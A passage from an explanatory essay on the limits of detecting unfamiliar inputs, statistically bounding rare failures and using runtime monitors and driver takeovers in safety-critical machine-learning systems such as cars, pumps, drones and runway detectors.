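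Li and colleagues appear to contradict Young on epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example, the epistemic term never shrinks. Li and colleagues argue that a model given unlimited familiar data becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as its training set grew.

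Both can be right because they use different sets of candidate models. The candidates for the Bayesian last layer are all linear formulas, and enough familiar data narrow them to one, which then applies everywhere. Young's set includes two candidates that agree on all the training data and differ only at X = 1, so those data can never distinguish them. The designers' choice of candidates therefore determines whether any uncertainty remains far from the data.

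### When familiar examples are enough

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It considers a collection of possible worlds, each with its own distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error converges to the lowest achievable error in every world as its training set grows.

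Let α now stand for the share of unfamiliar inputs in service, R_in(h) for the error of detector h on familiar inputs, and R_out(h) for its error on unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

lowest mixed error = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

for every value of α from 0 up to 1. In effect, one detector must be able to do both jobs as well as two specialised detectors could. This fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as with the loose coupling, whose readings match those of a healthy pump. A detector that accepts the reading misses every loose coupling, and one that rejects it stops healthy pumps. The better choice depends on how common loose couplings are, which familiar examples can't show.

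Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected neural networks can learn it in every non-overlapping world only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, and the guarantee applies only as the training set grows without limit.

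Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which needs neither a threshold nor α, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The difficulty of choosing a threshold without knowing α therefore cannot be the only reason for the earlier results.

The positive results depend on extra assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. The idea is simple:

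1. Accept a new input if it lies within τ of a training example, and reject it otherwise.
2. Unfamiliar inputs are all more than τ away from familiar ones, so the detector never accepts any.
3. At first it rejects many familiar inputs, but this error shrinks towards zero as examples fill the familiar region.

This closely resembles the GE method described earlier, which looks for training examples within a distance ε of each input. The proof supports such a method only if ε is smaller than the real gap, and familiar data don't show how wide the gap is. Almost any sensible ε would work for the cracked impeller, but there may be no gap for a new fault that resembles normal wear.

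Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a gap if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly enough. They suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data and test collections have such helpful properties. This is plausible for the tests, since researchers often take unfamiliar pictures from a separate collection with different subjects and styles, which makes a gap likely. It is much less clear whether there is also a gap for road hazards, and Fang and colleagues call the theory of cases where unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones an open question.

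### Far from the data but already settled

An input can be far from every training example even when those examples determine its answer. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with the function sin(x² + y²), which oscillates with distance from the origin. They used 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of 2.2 to 4. The task is to predict a number, but the argument also applies to labels.

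A sine repeats every 2π. A model that uses this period can match some distant test points to training points with the same value. In the experiment, 56.3% of the distant points had such a match. The other 43.7% fell in parts of the cycle that the training points didn't cover.

The usual warning signs, distance from the training data and disagreement between networks, were misleading. The settled points were farther from the training data on average (1.16, against 0.82 for the others), and six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). A system that refused the most distant or most disputed inputs would therefore have tended to refuse the wrong ones. The networks did badly on both groups, and their disagreement was only about a quarter of their actual error.

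Rocha and colleagues conclude that whether data determine an answer depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of rules the system considers. For example, the data determine the value at a distant point if the rule must repeat every 2π, but not if it can be any smooth curve. On their account, engineers cannot use any score added to a finished network to decide when it should abstain unless they also specify which rules are possible.

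A search over formulas found the exact rule from the training points alone, but the researchers had included sine in its list of operations. When they removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning. That formula outscored the alternatives by far more than the margin required to count as a clear winner. The only sign of the error was its poor fit to the training points, which was easy to see because the data contained no noise. With noisy pump readings, engineers would find it harder to tell whether a poor fit came from a wrong formula or from ordinary scatter.

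The experiment is therefore better evidence against treating distance from the training data as a measure of ignorance than for replacing neural networks with formula searches. Formula searches look for short formulas, and nobody has one for what a pedestrian looks like. A distance-based detector that stops a car too often is still safer than one that never stops it, provided the car can stop safely.

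### Information from outside the labelled data

Young's example weakens the second view less than the first. All the training examples have X = 0, so a detector that compares the new input with them flags X = 1 as new, even though it can't determine the label. The proof concerns uncertainty about the label, which is a separate problem from recognising that an input is new.

The first view isn't refuted either. A Bayesian model that includes the hidden bit gives exactly the right epistemic uncertainty at X = 1 without any training examples there. That uncertainty comes from the two possible answers the designer put into the model, not from the familiar data.

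Defenders of both views can therefore argue that useful systems never rely on labelled data alone. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point about priors. Many versions of a large network fit the training data equally well, so the data alone can't determine which one training produces. In practice, that also depends on the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights. These choices amount to assumptions even if nobody writes them down, and engineers can at least try to make them well.

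Physical knowledge is one way to improve the set of candidate models. An engineer who knows that impellers crack can include a model in which violent vibration has a cause other than a worn bearing. That model is consistent with the data on healthy and worn pumps, though those data alone would give no reason to include it. With it in the set, the candidates give different diagnoses for the reading of 12 mm/s, and the system can report that it is uncertain. This helps only with faults that an engineer can describe at least roughly.

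Pretraining adds information on a larger scale. In Young's terms, it changes where the data come from, so his result about ordinary samples doesn't apply. Li and colleagues agree that training on many more classes generally improves detection. They also tested a very large network already pretrained on pictures from across the internet. On the hard ImageNet test, even the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse. Pretraining therefore reduces the problem considerably, but only for objects that resemble something on the internet.

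The proofs show that no detector can learn only from familiar examples and work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. They also give engineers good reason not to treat ensemble disagreement as a measure of ignorance, and not to assume that a system has become safer on inputs the data don't cover because disagreement falls as they collect more data. The proofs don't rule out detectors that work under a stated assumption, such as a minimum gap, or scores that usually rank strange inputs above familiar ones. The results on photographs suggest that such assumptions often hold well enough to make a detector useful.

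This assumption is a problem for a safety engineer because it concerns the region without data. The waterworks could assume that every new fault will lie at least three standard deviations from its recorded readings. Thousands more records of healthy and worn pumps would fit that assumption, but the first loose coupling would show that it was false.

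## Can the remaining unknowns be measured before deployment?

If the waterworks can't tell from its records how often loose couplings will occur, it could run the classifier on trial and count what goes wrong. Supporters of the third view hope that enough testing will show when the remaining unknowns are rare enough to accept. Supporters of the fourth view want safeguards in any case, because they doubt that anyone can test for long enough.

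Engineers can count failures without listing the possible causes. A test car that hits a carnival float has failed, whether or not its designers thought of carnival floats. An upper limit on the rate of all failures is therefore also an upper limit on the rate of failures from unknown unknowns. However, establishing a low limit requires many hours of testing.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn is ln 20, or about 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. After n hours without a failure, engineers therefore take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a method known as the rule of three.

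A thousand hours without failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.003 per hour. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual figure for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. This target is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

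Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough to make measuring very low failure rates practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

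Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate can take too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% after testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

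A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see another long run without failure as the only way to rule this out. A cautious tester of a classifier would start that run again after every retraining.

Systems that receive few inputs are an exception, because a computer can test them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

test time = R · K · t / P

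where R is the time needed to run one test, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. With R at 0.1 seconds and the same target as before, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.32 years. The pump classifier could easily be such a system. However, 1.32 years of testing at that speed means about 400 million readings, each with a correct label to check the answer against, and the waterworks has several thousand.

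### What a fleet record can bound

Cars have a looser target than airliners if human drivers are the standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 25 mph. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula at 95% confidence.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event needed to show a rate no higher |
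|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles, and a single death would raise that requirement. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

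Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had eleven crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their death rate is about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. If each of the two injury crashes injured one person, the 95% interval for the injury rate runs from 19 to 556 per 100 million miles, so the rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to seven times it.

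A much larger fleet could show that it injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but not that it kills fewer. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, injures 40 people and kills nobody. The interval for injuries is then 29 to 54, clearly below the human rate of 77, but the upper bound for deaths is 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

Even then, the bound holds only for the software version and the conditions that produced the record. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody can yet convert a result from one environment to another. For example, a hundred million miles of driving in a dry desert city provide almost no evidence of how the same cars would handle snow.

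### Estimating what nobody has seen

A failure count ignores useful information about surprises that did no harm. Good–Turing estimation uses it. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing arrived at the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

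A carmaker can estimate how often its cars will meet new kinds of scene by counting the kinds that appear only once in its log. Suppose the log has 100,000 scenes, and 40 kinds of scene, such as a sofa in the road, appear exactly once. A scene picked at random from the log then has a probability of 40/100,000, or 0.0004, of being of a kind not found among the other 99,999. The next scene on the road should be about as likely to be of a new kind. If the car logs one scene a minute, it will meet a new kind roughly every 42 hours.

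The estimate has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. For 100,000 scenes, that is a typical error of about 0.0025, six times the estimate. The true error is probably much smaller here, because the worst case requires many rare kinds and would normally leave far more than 40 singletons in the log. But the smallest estimate above zero is 1/n, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would require a billion scenes, and an estimate of zero wouldn't prove that nothing new remains.

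The 0.0004 is also the combined probability of all unseen kinds of scene, so it doesn't show how dangerous any one of them is. The next new scene might be an unusual billboard or a child in a carnival costume. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability of each kind by a weight for its risk. This works for kinds that are rare in the data, but nobody has a weight for an unseen kind.

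The estimate also depends on how the engineers divide observations into kinds. If the waterworks engineers recognise only "healthy" and "worn bearing", they have seen both thousands of times and the estimate is zero, although cracked impellers exist. If they treat every combination of vibration and temperature to two decimal places as its own kind, almost every reading is the only one of its kind and the estimate is close to 1. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 kinds by activity, 44 when they also counted the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement.

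With a still finer division, they report that about 95% of service conditions belong to kinds recorded fewer than five times. They calculated this figure by setting the probability of each kind equal to its share of the recordings, which gives every unseen kind a probability of zero. The figure therefore measures how thinly the data cover the kinds that are present, and provides little information about missing kinds. The recordings also came from only two people, and each recording overlapped the next by half, so they were far from independent.

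The same problem would affect a car's log. A carnival float that stays in view for ten seconds can fill 300 video frames. If the engineers count frames, the float is no longer a singleton, so the estimate falls even though the car has met only one float. Counting separate encounters avoids this, but the estimate still assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. When a new type of electric scooter goes on sale, the estimate of 0.0004 no longer applies, because it was based on traffic without that scooter.

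### When to stop testing

Developers who track the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure, and stop testing when it looks low enough, tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

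The mathematics resembles gambling. Imagine someone who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. Each test multiplies their money by

1 + λ · (u − new)

where "new" is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the stake. If the chance is really u or more, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching twenty times the starting sum is at most 5%. A gambler who does reach it has good evidence that the chance is below u. With u at 0.001 and the largest stake, this takes about 3,000 tests without a new kind of failure, which is the rule of three again. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting points. This costs some extra tests, but it lets the bound recover from the early period in which nearly every failure is new.

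Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on records of AI systems that write software. On the software records, its bounds were tighter than Good–Turing bounds corrected for repeated looks at the data, and even than uncorrected ones, which are valid for only a single look.

In its basic form, the guarantee requires independent tests drawn from the conditions of service. An extension allows for a known difference between test and service conditions, but not for an unnoticed one. The method also depends on someone recognising each failure. The waterworks, for example, would have logged its needless bearing replacement as a success.

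### Starting from a belief

If direct evidence is too scarce, engineers can add what they already believe about the system. Littlewood and Strigini show how much this matters. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure,

probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

In one example, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours. In another, engineers who can test for only 1,000 hours but want to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially have to believe that before they start testing.

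A good record with earlier products is a weak justification for the belief. If all n systems built with a company's method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from no opinion. Ten successes give 92%, and this assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, but software engineers have no agreed way to measure that similarity.

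Few engineers could defend a complete probability distribution for a failure rate that nobody has measured. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for only part of one and then uses the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose that design reviews leave a carmaker with confidence θ that its car's death rate is at most ε, a tenth of the human rate p. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After m miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then no lower than

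θe^(−εm) / (θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−pm))

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Prior confidence of 90% reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by almost three quarters, and 95% removes the need for any driving because the carmaker has then assumed the conclusion. The method makes the assumption visible, which is better than leaving it unstated, but it can't show whether 90% was reasonable. The reviewers' confidence didn't account for carnival floats if they had never thought of them.

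Engineers can also rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a claim such as "the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³", as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe. If engineers are 99% sure of this claim and know nothing about how the system behaves if it is false, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 1, or about 1.1%, with most of that coming from the 1% doubt.

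### Doubt inside a safety argument

In practice, developers write a safety argument and rarely rely on one number. In this argument, evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support the claim that the system is acceptably safe. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines how much doubt each step leaves, using a four-level scale. The table adds questions about the pump to this scale.

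| Level | Source of doubt | Question for the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | How much does the number of errors vary from month to month? |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured figure | How wide is the confidence interval around the error rate? |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | Did the trial include old pumps and cold weather? |
| 4 | Limited knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work | Could a pump fail in a way that neither sensor registers? |

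The rule of three covers the first two levels. Good–Turing estimation covers part of the third, as long as the trial sampled the right conditions. Burton and Herd place unknown unknowns at the fourth, where they think engineers can no longer get reliable numbers and have to use qualitative judgement. They call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in service the assurance gap, and find it especially sensitive to doubt at the third and fourth levels. More test hours of the same kind would therefore narrow the confidence interval, but most of the gap could remain.

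Burton and Herd apply the scale to a network that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, so the claim that the developers have described all relevant inputs stays at the fourth level. Adding a novelty detector doesn't solve this, because the developers then have to show that it works on unfamiliar inputs, which are rare and which they can't define either. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with artificial data. They also suggest reducing what the developers need to know by setting simpler requirements, such as detecting every obstacle whether or not it is human, and tighter limits on where the system operates.

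Other researchers have tried to give each step of the argument a confidence score and combine the scores into one. Burton and Herd object that the scores are themselves uncertain and subjective. They want developers to keep checking the argument's assumptions in service and to restrict or withdraw the system if new evidence contradicts them.

### The testers' reply

Defenders of testing can answer that the enormous totals assume the least efficient kind of test, which is driving a car around until something happens. The trade publication GlobalSpec lists alternatives from Kalra and Paddock's report, including simulators, scenario tests, mathematical models and pilot studies. Guided failure search, as in the runway study, finds failures in a thousand simulated tests that random testing would need far more tests to find.

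Computers have strengthened this reply. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real hardware, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that judges each result can be trusted.

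For unknown unknowns, the main doubt is whether the simulator leaves something out. Suppose it reproduces everything a car meets except conditions that arise in one hour out of 100,000, and the car has a serious accident in one in a hundred of those hours. The omitted conditions alone then cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, a hundred times the airliner target of 10⁻⁹. Ten billion simulated hours without a failure would not lower that figure. To claim 10⁻⁹ from simulation, engineers must already know from some other source that the omitted conditions contribute less than that.

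Another way to reduce testing time is to divide the system into parts and test each one separately. If two independent safeguards each fail in one hour out of 32,000, both fail together in about one hour in a billion. Showing this rate for one safeguard takes about 95,000 hours of testing, or a little over a year with ten copies running at once. Butler and Finelli accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption of independence, because showing that joint failures occur in less than one hour in a billion would again take billions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Unfamiliar inputs tend to be difficult for similar classifiers in the same way.

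Measurement can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software. Testing may be able to confirm the required reliability of a system that receives few inputs, has a simple task and tolerates one failure in 10,000 demands.

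IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini think developers of systems that need ultra-high reliability should either not deploy them or admit to having limited confidence in them. Regulators could also set a looser requirement for the first years of service, which would openly make deployment a political decision about how much risk the public should accept.

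## Does a warning prevent the harm?

A regulator who approves a system with some unmeasured risk will probably want it to raise an alarm when its classifier is unreliable. The component that does this, called a monitor, may be a novelty detector, a threshold on the classifier's confidence or a simple rule about the sensor data. Scores such as AUROC measure how well a monitor ranks inputs, but whether its alarms prevent harm also depends on how rare the danger is and what the system can do after an alarm.

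### Most alarms are false

Suppose a car's monitor flags 95% of novel camera frames and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If its scores for both kinds of frame are normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.99, higher than nearly all results in the earlier comparisons. Suppose also that one frame in 10,000 is novel. A million frames then divide as follows.

| | Novel frames | Ordinary frames |
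|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 949,905 |

Only about 0.2% of the alarms are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. Responding to every alarm makes sense only if responding to a real one prevents about 530 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes.

If a stricter threshold cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 ordinary frames, the monitor catches only 33 of the 100 novel frames, and three in four alarms are still false.

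Another remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring five in a row would leave more than 90 hours between false alarms. The monitor would still have a 77% chance of flagging all of the first five frames that show a novel object. The fifth frame arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in that time.

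However, successive frames look alike, so the errors are not independent. An odd but harmless billboard that triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it until the car has passed. If all the false flags came from such scenes, each lasting 20 frames, the filter would leave 2,500 false alarms, or one every 40 seconds. A longer filter would remove more of them, but the car would travel further before responding. Uber's car in Tempe, moving at 44 mph, travelled about 20 metres during the one-second pause that Uber had programmed.

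### Unfamiliar does not always mean wrong

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a classifier's errors, because a classifier can also mislabel familiar pictures. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector by flagging exactly the test pictures they knew to be unfamiliar. They tested it with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, including new classes, altered photographs and adversarial attacks. In more than half of the tests with new classes, the detector missed over 7% of the classifier's errors.

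That share depends on the mix of familiar and novel pictures in the test, and the mix on a road would be much less favourable. One of the networks labelled 93.7% of familiar pictures correctly. If a car's classifier were equally accurate, it would mislabel about 63,000 familiar frames in a million frames that included 100 novel ones, and the perfect detector would catch none of those errors. Many of them would be harmless, but mislabelling a pedestrian is as dangerous in a familiar frame as in a novel one.

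A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs also rejects correct labels. When the researchers doubled the brightness of the pictures, the same network still labelled 80% of them correctly. A detector that flagged them all would discard four correct labels for each error. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test how well monitors catch the classifier's errors. The six monitors they compared ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at catching errors.

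### What refusing costs

When a classifier may refuse to answer, engineers describe it by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those inputs. A stricter threshold for answering usually reduces both.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues study classifiers that withhold predictions suspected to be wrong, so that the rest of the system can handle those cases. An ideal classifier of this kind would withhold every wrong prediction and no correct ones. They tested a check on the input, a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and a wrapper that withholds the prediction if either test fails. The data included records of network attacks and of leaks in a control system, as well as photographs. To imitate unknown inputs, they left some types of attack and leak out of the training data and altered 30% of the test photographs.

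| Task and safeguard | Errors before | Errors after | Refusals | Share of refusals that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, both checks | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24.5% | 41% |
| Leaks, input check | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |
| Leaks, 80% confidence threshold | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Photographs, both checks | 40.8% | 13.9% | 52.4% | 51% |

The attack detector made far fewer errors, but it rejected a quarter of its inputs, and most of those rejections were unnecessary. The photograph classifier rejected more than half of its inputs.

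The leak detector's results depended heavily on the type of check. Its confidence threshold refused almost no inputs, so the classifier must have been confident about nearly all its errors, as the pump classifier was about the cracked impeller. The input check was almost ideal, refusing about as many inputs as there were unfamiliar leaks in the test. But this check is also a classifier, and classifiers that separate known from unknown inputs normally learn from examples of both. If its examples included the type of leak missing from the main classifier's training data, that leak was new only to the main classifier.

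Some designs try to recover refused inputs. In a longer journal article with the same main title, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) add recovery blocks, which pass the input to a second classifier if the system rejects the first one's answer. They recommend recovery blocks where accuracy matters most and input checks where the system can tolerate more refusals.

### Testing the whole machine

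Researchers can test whether a monitor prevents harm by running the same scenarios with and without it, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for such tests. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. The paper applies these measures to a simulated car and to a drone's emergency landing system, first judging the monitor's individual decisions and then their consequences.

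| Machine | What they judged | Share of hazard removed | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single frames | 76% | 6.5% |
| Car | Accidents | 50% | 80% |
| Drone | Each possible landing zone | 80% | Not measured |
| Drone | The zone finally chosen | 34% | Not measured |

In the car test, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran 53 drives with disturbances such as smoke, glare and faulty pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the picture lost contrast or if detected objects changed implausibly between frames. It wrongly flagged only about one frame in 15, but each drive had up to 220 frames and a single alarm ended the drive. The monitor prevented four of the eight accidents that happened without it. The test overstated this safety benefit because the simulated car stopped instantly, and it overstated the disruption from false alarms because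 the car never restarted.

The drone has to land because it has lost track of its position. A network proposes landing zones, and the monitor examines them at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. A false alarm can therefore directly reduce safety, because rejecting a good zone can put the drone down on a road.

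### A monitor that fails with the classifier

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway for a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approved approach. The second compares basic properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal features resemble those from its correct detections. The network failed on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed runways absent from its training data.

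| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but only 24% of the images they rejected were errors, compared with 20% if they had rejected images at random. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell from 20.2% to 17.7%. The position check, however, enforces the approved conditions and isn't meant to predict errors.

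The internal monitor did best on these images but poorly on corrupted ones. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the internal monitor caught only 6% of those failures. This monitor uses the network's features for detected runways, so noise that disrupts those features also disrupts the monitor. When the network detects no runway, the monitor probably has nothing to examine. The image-property monitor caught every failure under the same noise, but only because it rejected every image.

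A classification experiment by Guerin and colleagues compares shared and separate features more directly. They built two monitors of the same kind, one using the classifier's own features and the other using features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. On a test that included pictures with altered lighting, the monitor with shared features caught 23% of the classifier's errors and the one with separate features caught 57%. The separate monitor also rejected twice as many correctly classified pictures, but 38% of all the pictures it rejected had been misclassified, compared with 32% for the shared monitor, which did no better than rejecting pictures at random.

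Separate features don't guarantee that a monitor will catch the classifier's failures either. With moderate frosted blur, the runway network failed on 39% of images, and the internal and image-property monitors each caught only about one in six of these failures. As with redundant classifiers, a low average miss rate gives little protection against inputs that mislead both the classifier and its monitor, so engineers need to measure how often the two fail on the same input. Khokhar and colleagues describe a similar measure for groups of classifiers, called double fault, which is the share of cases that all of them get wrong.

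### When stopping is not safe

The value of an alarm also depends on what the system can do in response. Zoppi and colleagues point out that refusals suit railways well, because a conventional railway system already treats a component as faulty if it gives no output for several cycles, and can then stop. A road vehicle can often brake. In aerospace, they write, stopping is not an option, so the system has to tolerate the missing output.

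An aircraft on approach can abandon the landing and climb away, but it must land before it runs out of fuel. The three runway monitors together rejected about 41% of images. If one rejected image were enough to abandon a landing, hardly any approach would succeed. Dario and colleagues conclude that even used individually, the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. The same rejection rate would matter less at the waterworks if it had a spare pump, although the technicians would soon complain about the frequent warnings. Run-time assurance is limited in the same way, because its simple controller needs a safe action to take.

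### Handing over to a person

Many designs use a human driver as the fallback. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the warning must give the driver more time than the takeover requires, or the driver may not complete it safely.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a distracted group probably includes some very slow drivers.

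*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62, among 30 people in a simulator. If the times were normally distributed, about one in 44 would exceed 4.4 seconds. Real drivers may be slower. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment and that averages hide much slower individuals, who matter most for collisions. They add that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

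Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily do so safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. At 30 m/s, a car covers 210 metres in seven seconds, so the monitor would have to recognise the danger from that far away to give seven seconds' warning. Any filtering over time would increase that distance.

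Some cars on the market give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. The vehicles signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. The paper cites an average reaction time of 2.72 seconds from earlier research, so an average driver who relied on the warning would start to respond more than two seconds after the car had left its lane.

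### When a whole fleet asks for help

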